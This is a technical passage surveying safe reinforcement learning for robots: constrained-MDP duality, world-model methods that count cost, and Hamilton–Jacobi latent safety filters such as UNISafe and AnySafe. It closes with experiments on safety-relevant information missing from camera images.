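In general, the best Lagrange multiplier gives only an upper bound on the reward achievable within the limit, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the achievable reward. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for constrained MDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the limit (Slater's condition). In the delivery example, a multiplier of 13.33 makes the two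 routes equally attractive, and the bound is then 6 + 0.1 × 13.33 = 7.33, which equals the best achievable reward.

The proof by Paternain and colleagues relies on the fact that, given any two policies, a third exists whose state-action frequencies are a weighted average of theirs. They use the Markov property to write expected reward and cost in terms of these frequencies. They also cover policies represented by neural networks, provided that the network can approximate any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state. The resulting error in the frequencies is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

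Slater's condition cannot hold for the strictest limit, zero, because no policy can have a cost below zero. A finite problem still has no duality gap in that case, since it is a linear program. Even with no gap, the algorithm may end with an unsafe policy. When the Lagrange multiplier is just below 13.33, the cart always takes the fast route and makes three times the permitted contacts, and when it is just above, the cart always takes the slow route. An algorithm that keeps adjusting the multiplier can alternate between the two routes, so its average over training meets the limit but its last policy may not.

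### When the encoder merges states

A learned encoder can break the mixing argument. Suppose the cart now passes two junctions. Turning left at both takes it along the fast route, turning right at both takes it along the slow route, and turning once each way leads to a dead end with no reward and no contacts. If the state records the first turn, the best policy is to toss a weighted coin at the first junction and repeat the same turn at the second, which again gives 7.33.

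If the encoder maps both junctions to the same latent state and keeps no memory, the policy must turn left with the same probability p at both. Its expected reward is 10p² + 6(1 − p)² and its expected number of contacts is 0.3p². The best such policy within the limit always turns right and earns 6. The Lagrangian bound is still 7.33, so there is now a gap of 1.33. At the Lagrange multiplier that gives this bound, always turning left and always turning right score equally, so an optimiser could settle on always turning left, which breaks the limit.

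The agent can close this gap by remembering its first turn. More generally, an agent in a constrained partially observable MDP uses memory by planning on the belief, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything it has observed. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines the standard version, which limits expected cost calculated from the initial belief, and then studies limits that also apply later in a run.

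Planning on beliefs makes the theory apply again, but the agent still lacks information about its state. In a grid task in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), the best constrained policy earns 4.162 when the agent observes its state. With noisy and ambiguous observations, the approximate optimum under the same cost limit earns 3.426, or 18% less. Calculating a belief also requires a list of the hidden states and their probabilities. Dreamer's recurrent memory can play a similar role, but its training does not guarantee that it retains everything a belief would contain.

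### A bound that was already empty

Achiam and colleagues wanted policies to respect the limit throughout training. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization, keeps each new policy close to the previous one and estimates the change in cost from data collected under the previous one. They prove that the new policy's expected cost satisfies

J(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ is the step size, a limit on the average KL divergence between the two policies. The worst-case advantage, ε, is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step.

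With a step size of 0.01, a discount of 0.99 and a worst-case advantage of 0.1, the possible excess over the limit is

√0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.01² ≈ 140.

If the cost of each step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so every policy satisfies the bound, including one that touches the wall at every step. Reducing the possible excess to 1 would require a step size about 20,000 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues say that the update with a full guarantee takes steps too small to be practical, and they present their algorithm as an approximation to it.

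The theorem holds for any policy, including a network that first encodes an image, as long as the states in the formula are the true ones. It therefore still holds when the encoder is learned. It gives no useful guarantee at these settings, but learned states did not cause this weakness.

### Counting cost in a world model

An agent with a world model needs fewer real runs, so it does less harm during training. But its policy learns to limit the cost that the model predicts, which may differ from the real cost.

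*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, an early method of this kind for agents that observe only images. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) combined Lagrangian penalties and planning with DreamerV3. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presented methods meant to keep the agent within the limit during training as well. The 2026 paper's method is called SOOPER. In these papers' simulated tasks, the simulator provides the true cost of each step.

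| Method | Where the method counts cost | What its developers prove | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | Imagined runs, using the highest estimate from several models | No safety theorem | Within the limit of 25 per episode on all six Safety Gym tasks |
| SafeDreamer | Imagined runs; one variant sets its multiplier from real episodes | No safety theorem | Nearly 0 on five image-based tasks; 2.2 per episode in a driving simulator |
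| ActSafe | Imagined runs, with a pessimistic estimate of cost | Expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability, if the agent observes the state | 0 during learning on two small tasks with observed states; lower than LAMBDA's on images |
| SOOPER | Real cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast | The same kind of guarantee, also for observed states | Safer than the methods compared, in simulation |

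LAMBDA guards against model error by sampling several world models consistent with the data and using the highest predicted cost. This method relies on the assumption that the true dynamics are among the plausible models. Even if the sampling were perfect, the true cost from a given state would exceed the highest of five samples about one time in six. The policy also trains on about 12 million imagined steps for each real episode of 1,000 steps, which gives the optimiser many opportunities to exploit errors that all the sampled models share.

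Pessimism about the model also weakens the duality result. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the duality gap is positive when a transition probability is known only to lie in an interval. The gap disappears when the probability is known exactly. LAMBDA solves a slightly different problem, because it is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, but the proof by Paternain and colleagues does not cover that problem either.

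SafeDreamer plans 15 steps ahead and scales the predicted cost up to the length of a full episode. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 2, a plan passes only if its predicted cost over those 15 steps is below about 0.03. Huang and colleagues did not set the limit to zero for image-based tasks because the cost model can predict a small positive cost even in a completely safe state, and the planner might then reject every plan.

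SafeDreamer also trains the world model to predict cost, which encourages the encoder to keep information about hazards the agent has already encountered. The world model that Mootz and colleagues used in their maze was not trained to predict cost. Huang and colleagues found that the size of the latent state and the reconstruction loss both strongly affected how far the agent could reduce its cost.

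Setting the multiplier from real episodes does not solve the problem if the latent state omits a hazard. Contacts with the hazard raise the multiplier, but the model still predicts zero cost for a plan that runs into it, so the penalty on that plan remains zero. The real cost can reveal that something is wrong, but it does not identify what the planner should avoid.

Two 2026 papers extend these methods to larger systems. *SafeDojo* trains robot policies that follow written instructions, using imagined video with a cost for collisions. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* trains teams of agents in a world model that predicts cost. In one continuous-control task, agents met a tight cost limit when predicted cost had the same weight as reward, but not when an automatically adjusted multiplier set the weight. The failure seems to have come from how the multiplier was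 adjusted rather than from the model's cost predictions.

### Keeping within the limit during training

ActSafe starts from a few policies that are known to be safe. It explores where its model's predictions are most uncertain and adds a new policy only when a pessimistic estimate of its cost stays within the limit. Its theorem assumes that the dynamics satisfy a smoothness condition with known bounds and that the noise is Gaussian. The guarantee uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches error bars to its predictions. Under these assumptions, the error bars contain the true dynamics everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ, and with that probability the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode.

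For images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of latent world models and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. The theorem does not extend to this version, because models trained on the same images can agree on a wrong prediction. The latent space also changes as the encoder trains, so there is no fixed function for the error bars to contain. The agent also first collects data for 200,000 steps without a penalty for unsafe behaviour. ActSafe describes ensuring safety from randomly initialised networks without prior knowledge as impractical.

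SOOPER requires a cautious fallback policy from the start. At each step, it adds the real cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the proposed action and then switching to the fallback. Ignoring discounting, if the limit is 5 and the cost so far is 3, a forecast of 1.5 lets the agent go ahead, while a forecast of 2.5 triggers the fallback. The real cost is correct whatever encoder the agent uses, so only the forecast depends on the model. This works well for small costs that accumulate, but if a single contact is a disaster, measuring its cost afterwards is too late to help.

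The forecast in Wendl and colleagues' theorem includes a large penalty for model uncertainty. Suppose each step costs at most 1, the state has four variables, the discount is 0.99 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the error bars are two units of uncertainty wide on each side, and the theorem's other constant is 1, the penalty is

99 × (1 + √4) × 2 / 0.1 = 5,940

per unit of uncertainty at each step. To add less than 1 to the forecast over roughly 100 discounted steps, the model's uncertainty has to be about 60,000 times smaller than the noise. The theorem supports the design, but it is a weak basis for certifying a trained network.

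### Theorems that cover learned features

In a linear MDP, each transition probability has the form

P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩,

where φ and μ are short vectors and the brackets mean that one multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. The agent knows the features φ in advance. For this case, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, present an algorithm that satisfies the constraint on expected totals in every episode of learning, however many states there are.

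A low-rank MDP has the same form, but the features are unknown. The algorithm has to learn them and also make sure that the resulting policy meets the constraint (*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, 2026). In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that their algorithm's total violation over K episodes grows roughly in proportion to √K, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero. If violations from the random actions needed to learn the features are included, the total grows like K^(3/4).

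This total is a soft violation, in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones. If expected contacts alternate between 0 and 0.2 under a limit of 0.1, the soft violation is zero after every pair of episodes. A second algorithm in the same paper bounds the hard violation, which adds up only the amounts above the limit. Zhou and colleagues state that neither result guarantees safety in every episode during learning.

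The assumptions are strong:

- The transition probabilities have exactly the low-rank form.
- The learner chooses from a finite set of candidate models that includes the true one, and can find the best fit.
- Some policy meets the limit with room to spare.
- The learner can restart the system to collect the samples it needs.

The agent also has to observe a Markov state. The theory can cover images if each image comes from only one underlying state. This special case is called a block MDP. A single image of the cart does not meet this condition because it does not show the cart's speed.

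The bound on soft violation is also far from practical. It includes a factor of |A|d²/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions and d is now the number of features. With four actions, 10 features and a discount of 0.99, this factor is 4 million. Zhou and colleagues scale the totals so that no episode can add more than 1 to the violation. If the constant hidden in the rate is 1, the bound improves on that maximum only after about 16 trillion episodes.

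### Testing expected cost on real episodes

There is a much simpler guarantee that survives a learned state. Expected cost is a property of the policy and the environment, and the encoder is just part of the policy. An engineer can freeze the whole system, run it for n independent episodes and record the cost of each. If every episode costs between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

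expected cost ≤ average cost + B √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The argument requires that the policy stay fixed and that the test episodes come from the conditions in which the policy will be used. Something other than the agent's own model must also measure the cost, because a cost decoder that misses a hazard would miss it in the test too. The argument holds even if the state is not Markov, the world model is inaccurate and the encoder omits some hazards.

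LAMBDA and SafeDreamer were each evaluated over 10 episodes of 1,000 steps. With a maximum cost of 1 per step, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 387, so an average cost of 2 per episode shows only that the expected cost is below 389. Results from several training runs cannot be combined into a larger test of one policy, because each run produces a different policy.

The bound is tighter when every observed episode has zero cost. After about 3,000 such episodes in a row, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one episode in 1,000 has any cost. Since an episode's cost is at most 1,000, the expected cost per episode is then below 1.

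Seldonian algorithms build this kind of test into training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains that they divide the data in two, use one part to choose a candidate policy, and use the other to calculate an upper bound on its unsafe behaviour. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the result as a high-probability guarantee about the deployed policy, which is stronger than a marginal guarantee.

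Repeated testing weakens the guarantee. If an engineer tests 20 unsafe policies on separate data, each with a 5% chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one passes is up to 64%. Dividing the 5% among the planned tests avoids this but requires more episodes. Any further training produces a new policy that needs its own test. Without a faithful simulator, the engineer has to run a possibly unsafe policy thousands of times to test it, which is acceptable when the failures are light contacts with a wall but not when they are crashes.

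## Reachability-based safety filters computed in a world model

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is meant to prevent all failures, whereas a limit on expected cost allows some. The method computes the states from which a machine can no longer avoid failure, so that a safety filter can intervene before the machine enters one of them.

### The point of no return

The designer starts with a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative when the state s is a failure. For the cart, ℓ(s) can be the distance to the wall, with negative values beyond the wall's surface. The method computes a value V(s), the lowest margin that will occur if the machine acts as safely as it can from s onwards. A cart at distance d and speed v that brakes at rate a has the value d − v²/(2a). At 1 m from the wall with brakes of 2 m/s², the value is 0.75 for a cart moving at 1 m/s and −1.25 for one moving at 3 m/s. The faster cart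 has not hit the wall yet, but it can no longer avoid it. The states with negative values form the unsafe set, which contains the failure set and is usually larger.

If f gives the next state, the value satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

The lowest margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin and the lowest margin after the best available action. Because this equation takes a minimum instead of adding up rewards, good behaviour later cannot make up for a failure. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) gives the continuous-time version, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs differential inequality.

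A switching filter checks the value of the state that each proposed action would lead to. If that value is at least zero, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the action whose next state has the highest value.

If the designer knows the dynamics and the failure set and has solved the equation exactly, a machine that starts in a state with a non-negative value never fails, whatever policy proposes the actions. By the equation, V(s) is at most the value after the best action, so from every state with a non-negative value some action leads to another such state, and the filter always takes such an action. V(s) is also at most ℓ(s), so every state the machine visits has a non-negative margin. This is the same induction as for a classical shield, and the filter likewise blocks only actions that would make failure unavoidable.

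The guarantee can also cover disturbances such as wind. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) defines the unsafe set as the states from which even the best control cannot prevent failure under an adversarial disturbance. The machine is then safe under every disturbance within the limits the designer assumed.

Exact solvers usually work on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the cart needs 10,000 grid points, but a system with six variables needs a trillion. Larger problems call for reinforcement learning, and for that the equation needs a change. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that the original equation is not a contraction, which means that repeated updates need not converge to a single answer. In fact, any constant below the lowest margin also solves it, and that solution rates every state as unsafe. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ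 just below 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

This discounted version has exactly one solution, which approaches the original value as γ approaches 1. For any smaller γ, the discounted value is at least as high as the true one, so it can overstate safety. Suppose the margin is 1 at every step until a slight failure, where it is −0.01. With γ = 0.9999, a state still gets a positive value if this failure is unavoidable but at least 100 steps away. A filter can allow for errors of this size by intervening at a threshold somewhat above zero.

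### Learned replacements for each part

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a latent safety filter for helping a robot avoid failures such as spilling sweets from an open bag. It is very hard to write a margin function for a spill, or equations for how the bag and its contents move, so the filter learns every part of the calculation.

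A classifier trained on images labeled "safe" or "failed" replaces the margin function. Its output is negative for latent states it classifies as failures. For the bag of sweets, the lead author marked the frame where the failure began in each of 1,300 recordings, which took about 2.5 hours. Unlike a distance to a wall, the size of the classifier's output has no physical meaning, so an engineer cannot tell from a value of 0.3 how close the system is to failure.

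A world model replaces the dynamics, and the filter trains on imagined runs that start from recorded images. In the car task, these runs last only 25 steps because longer ones could drift too far from the training data. Reinforcement learning replaces the exact solver because the latent state in that task has 544 numbers, too many for any grid to cover.

For world models with random transitions, the latent equation also averages the value over the possible next states, whereas the classical version assumes the worst disturbance. If an action has a 90% chance of leading to a value of 1 and a 10% chance of leading to −1, the average is 0.8, so the filter accepts the action even though it makes failure unavoidable one time in ten. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the worst of several samples could replace the average.

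They caution that any assurance, even from an optimal solution, extends no further than the recordings from which the classifier and the world model learned. The induction still works for an exact solution in a deterministic world model, but it proves only that imagined runs avoid whatever the classifier labels a failure. They claim no formal assurance for the filters they built, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

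### A car, two red blocks and a bag of sweets

The car task is simple enough to solve exactly, so the latent filter can be compared with the exact solution. A simulated car drives at 1 m/s, can turn left, turn right or go straight, and has to avoid a round obstacle. The filter receives an image and the car's heading, which together contain the whole state, so the task does not test what happens when the camera misses something relevant to safety.

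Nakamura and colleagues ran the fallback policy from 250 starting states that an exact controller can keep safe. The latent version kept 240 safe, and a version trained by reinforcement learning on the true state kept 246 safe. So even with the true state and dynamics, the approximate solution failed from four starting states that the theorem covers. The difference between 240 and 246 is small enough to be due to chance.

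As a monitor, the latent filter classified about 1% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for the filter that used the true state. But it classified more safe states as unsafe, about 3% compared with 1%.

In another test, the team removed right turns from the world model's training data. The filter then rated states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. This error is cautious, because the model was missing an escape that exists.

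The second task has no simple formula for failure. A simulated robot arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones. It may touch or tilt the red blocks but must not topple them. The team compared their filter with SQRL, a method based on constrained MDPs whose critic estimates the discounted risk of a future violation. Both methods used the same world model and failure classifier.

| Method, 50 trials each | Toppled a red block | Lifted the green block safely | Did not finish |
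|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| SQRL, looser threshold | 28% | 68% | 4% |
| SQRL, stricter threshold | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 20% | 80% | 0% |

The latent filter had 10 violations and the stricter version of SQRL had 11, but only the latent filter let the arm finish its task. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected a fallen block only at the last of 28 steps, while the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The value function therefore anticipated this failure rather than just recognising it, but the arm still toppled a block in a fifth of the trials.

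The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The team deliberately trained a poor policy on demonstrations of a person lifting the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. Without the seal, the policy usually spilled them. Nakamura and colleagues report that the filter reduced violations by 63.6%. Their percentages correspond to 11 spills in 15 runs without the filter and 4 in 15 with it. If the filter had no effect, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. Its size is uncertain, because 4 spills in 15 runs are compatible with a true spill rate of about 8% to 55% with the filter. Three of the four remaining spills involved a single sweet.

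The filter did not hinder a better policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. But it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The team suspects that the image encoder treats the bags as similar, while the learned dynamics apply only to the kind of bag in the training data.

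### Imagined escapes

When the training data lacks a hazard, the filter can overestimate safety. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on car runs that never entered one of two forbidden regions. When they used the model to simulate a drive into that region, the simulated car jumped from there to somewhere safe.

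Even rare errors of this kind can make a doomed state look safe, because the Bellman equation takes the maximum over actions and a single false escape is enough. If each of 20 candidate actions had an independent 2% chance of producing a false escape, the chance of at least one would be 33%. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the general problem that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

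Seo and colleagues treat unfamiliar transitions as failures. Their method, UNISafe, trains an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks start from different random weights but are trained on the same data, so their predictions tend to be similar for familiar transitions and to differ for unfamiliar ones.

Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution. UNISafe measures the entropy, or spread, of the combined predictions and subtracts the average entropy of the individual ones. If every network predicts the same wide distribution, the result is zero. The measure is therefore meant to respond to missing knowledge and not to randomness in the task itself. With u for this disagreement, ε for a threshold and κ for a positive scaling factor, the new margin is

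min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }.

This margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or the disagreement exceeds ε. Solving the Bellman equation with this margin gives a policy optimized to avoid both.

UNISafe scores how unusual a transition is, not just how unusual the resulting latent state is, because a car that has jumped to a safe place looks normal if only the resulting state is checked. In a test where the training data contained no failures, UNISafe recognised 95% of unsafe states, compared with 56% for a filter that judged only the latent state.

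### What the calibration of UNISafe covers

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal calibration on held-out recordings. For each recording, they find the level that 95% of its disagreement scores stay below. They then set ε to one of the higher levels, the 96th smallest of 100 in their block-plucking task. For a new run of the same kind as the training data, there is at least a 95% probability that at least 95% of its transitions fall below ε.

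This bound limits how often the filter mistakes familiar transitions for unfamiliar ones, but not how many hazards it misses. A broken ensemble that always reported zero disagreement would satisfy the bound with a threshold of zero and never detect anything. Seo and colleagues cannot calibrate on unseen hazards because they have no recordings of them. They describe their assurance as applying to a component, not the whole system.

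Mootz and colleagues calibrate on recorded hazards instead, so their bound limits how often the filter accepts a hazard. They prove that the next step leaves the set of recoverable states with probability at most δ, provided that a backup policy, such as the braking in their maze, can recover from the current state and the filter uses it whenever it refuses an action. The proof also requires exchangeability and a backup policy that can keep the machine safe indefinitely once it has recovered. With this kind of calibration, a poor score makes the filter refuse too many actions. At a 5% level, a filter whose score is unrelated to safety would refuse about 95% of safe actions.

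UNISafe's bound does not cover missed hazards, but experiments suggest that the method reduces them when unsafe data is scarce. Seo and colleagues trained filters for the car on 1,000 expert runs, which all avoid the unsafe set, plus a varying number of random runs. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

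| Random runs added | Latent safety filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 97% |

With 50 random runs, the original filter rated 30% of unsafe states as safe and UNISafe rated 5% as safe. From 181 difficult starts, UNISafe's fallback policy kept the car safe 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the original. Over all starts, which are mostly easy, the two were about equal at 97% and 98%. The team used the car's true position to switch off UNISafe's penalty for unfamiliar transitions outside the mapped area, which is help that a deployed filter would not have.

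In a simulated task where an arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, failures fell from 41% without a filter to 30% with the original filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode the policy in 38% of steps, against 7% for the original, and left 8% of runs unfinished. When a policy trained by imitation controlled the arm, the original filter increased failures from 44% to 51%, so a filter with a wrong value function can do more harm than no filter. UNISafe reduced failures to 15% with this policy but left 28% of runs unfinished.

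The largest difference came in a real game of Jenga, in which a robot arm pulls a block from a tower. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the original filter and in 8% with UNISafe.

They also propose stopping and asking a person for help when even the fallback action leads somewhere unfamiliar. That suits a robot arm that can hold still, but it isn't an option for a cart moving at 3 m/s towards a wall 1 m away.

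### Adjusting the filter while it runs

The networks in an ensemble can all make similar wrong predictions. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on a car with normal grip, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The model had not been trained on the zone, but the networks' predictions stayed similar enough that UNISafe's disagreement score remained below its threshold until the car crashed.

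A filter can also learn from its own errors during use. Adaptive conformal inference predicts a range for the next measurement, checks whether the measurement fell inside it, and adjusts the width of later ranges. It has a target miss rate α and a working miss rate αₜ, which determines the current width. After each step, it applies the update

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. Each miss then lowers the working rate by 0.04, which widens the range, and each hit raises it by 0.01. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row bring the working rate to zero. The range then becomes infinitely wide, so the next measurement cannot miss. Because the working rate stays within fixed limits, hits must outnumber misses by about four to one in the long run.

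After T steps, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (λT).

With these settings, the bound is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. A robot that acts 15 times a second completes 100 steps in under seven seconds, so the bound guarantees little for a single short task. The misses it permits may also cluster when the robot is in danger.

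Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use this procedure to adjust the threshold at which a latent filter intervenes. Their method, ACoFi, compares the predicted value of an action with an updated estimate based on the next image, and raises the threshold if predictions turn out too high. In two simulated driving tasks, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold. The guarantee, which they call soft, bounds the long-run rate at which the task policy's actions lead to a learned value below the required level. It doesn't certify the fallback policy, and the learned value may be wrong.

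ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the slippery zone. The value function was trained with a world model that had no slippery floors, so the prediction and the updated estimate were wrong in the same way.

Cao and Bansal instead compare the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the next image. Adaptive conformal inference turns these errors into a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find within that radius. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

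The radius has a cap, because a very wide search would include latent states that correspond to nothing physical. The cap adds a second allowance to the bound. For Cao and Bansal's experiments on a real robot arm, the theorem guarantees with at least 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 45% of steps in the long run. This bound applies only to prediction errors, and they state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee. Calibrating the cap also requires exchangeability, which can fail once the filter changes what the robot does.

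In those experiments, the arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team replayed successful and failed throws in 480 runs. When the images reached the world model ten steps late, the new filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best alternative. In a simulated task with similar disruptions, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar.

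The new filter reacts only after the model has made an error, which may be too late if the first error is large. It also depends on the encoder, because a variable the encoder drops is missing from both the predicted and the inferred latent state. Every filter here has the same difficulty with the wax, because an ordinary camera could not show that it was overheating.

### Constraints set at run time

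All these filters are trained for one fixed failure set, so a new constraint normally requires solving the Bellman equation again. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a constraint with an image of the situation to avoid, such as objects lying in a certain part of a table. A small network converts latent states into vectors that are similar when the situations are similar in the relevant way. A state counts as a failure if its vector is close enough to that of the constraint image. During training, any recorded image can serve as the constraint, so the value function learns to handle many constraints.

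Conformal calibration sets the closeness threshold using pairs of images labelled as similar. In the car task, the target is to recognise at least 99.5% of failures. Unlike UNISafe's bound, this bound concerns missed failures, but it covers only recognising a failure that has already happened. The filter also has to predict whether failure is still avoidable. For this, Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the value function. They prove that doing so is correct for a perfect solver and assume that their learned solver's errors are marginal.

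The monitor for the simulated car was tested with 50 different constraint images. The fallback policy kept the car safe for 92.4% of starting states, about the same as the 90.8% for a latent filter trained on a single constraint. A version that used the true state reached 98.8%. When a real robot arm swept sweets across a table, the sweets were in the forbidden area in less than 2% of recorded states.

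One variant gave the value function and the policy only the similarity vectors, without the latent states, and the car stayed safe from just 50.4% of starts. The vectors encode the car's position, which is enough to recognise a collision, but not its heading, which the policy needs to avoid one.

AnySafe works only for constraint images like those in the world model's training data, and it needs detailed labels to learn which situations are similar. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) extends the approach to constraints that the user describes in words.

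## Experiments with wax and rice: safety information missing from the latent state

A latent safety filter can prevent only the failures that its latent state represents. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested what happens when a robot's camera does not show something that safety depends on. Its first real-world task used a pan of wax, whose temperature an ordinary camera cannot measure. A 2026 revision, retitled *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, added an opaque bottle that may contain rice.

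### What a named variable allows

A classical controller can handle a variable it cannot measure. Suppose a designer knows that the wax starts between 56 and 58°C and warms by 0.08 to 0.12°C per second on the hot plate. After 100 seconds it will be between 64 and 70°C. A controller that lifts the pan within 116 seconds keeps the wax below 72°C without a thermometer, although the wax may have reached only 65°C by then.

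*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the general method, in which the controller keeps a belief about the state, uses the known dynamics to predict the next state, and corrects the belief by Bayes' rule after each observation. A Kalman filter represents the belief as a Gaussian distribution, and a particle filter represents it as a finite set of possible states.

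All of this requires a model with temperature in it, which a learned world model may lack.

### A pan of wax on a hot plate

A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The team used a colour camera and an infrared camera to record 180 runs in which a person moved the arm up and down, and labelled failures from the infrared images. They then trained one Dreamer world model on colour images alone and another on both kinds of image, and computed a latent safety filter in each.

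In the test, the task policy simply held the pan still, so only the filter could prevent overheating. The colour-only filter lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials, a failure rate of 85%. The filter that also received infrared images lifted it in all 20. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence, but the difference between the two filters is far too large to be due to chance.

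The colour-only filter intervened, on average, while the wax was still below the limit, so late reactions do not explain most of its failures. Its fallback policy usually left the pan where it was. When Kim and colleagues gave the colour-only world model a recorded sequence of actions that lifts the pan, it wrongly predicted a failure. The fallback policy had been trained to avoid predicted failures, so it avoided lifting the pan, the one action that would have helped. The car filter trained without right turns also failed to identify an escape, but that error only made it more cautious, whereas staying still above a hot plate is unsafe.

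The problem is clearer in a simulated version of the task, where a vehicle heats up on a hot plate, cools down elsewhere, and fails if it gets too hot. The colour images show burns only after the vehicle has left the plate. The colour-only filter kept the vehicle on the plate, where it overheated without visible burns, while the filter with infrared images drove it off in time. The failure labels were correct in both cases, but the classifier could not recognise overheating on the plate from colour images, so the colour-only filter in effect avoided visible burns rather than overheating.

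### A bottle that may contain rice

In the second task, a robot tips an opaque bottle, which causes a spill if the bottle is full but is harmless if it is empty. Kim and colleagues used 650 recorded trajectories and compared a model that receives colour images with one that also receives touch-sensor readings.

The controller works by looking ahead:

1. The task policy proposes 16 actions, which take about one second.
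2. The world model predicts eight future frames, and a classifier gives each a probability of a spill.
3. If the highest of these probabilities is below a threshold, the robot carries out the first eight actions and the policy proposes again. Otherwise the robot holds still.

The colour-only model rated a spill as unlikely for more than half of the action sequences that caused one.

The wax task has an estimation gap, meaning the current observation does not reveal a quantity that safety depends on. A colour image may not show that the wax has already overheated. The rice task has a prediction gap, meaning the model cannot anticipate a failure that is easy to see once it happens. A colour image clearly shows spilled rice, but by then it is too late to stop the pour.

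### Measuring an estimation gap

To detect estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the safety label, which measures how uncertain the label is before we see the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing by H(Y) gives the fraction of the initial uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 to 1.

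Two detectors can have the same accuracy but supply different amounts of information about safety. Suppose 10 of 100 frames are unsafe. A detector that labels every frame safe is 90% accurate and supplies no information. A detector that flags 20 frames, including all 10 unsafe ones, is also 90% accurate, but it supplies 57% of the available information because every unflagged frame is safe.

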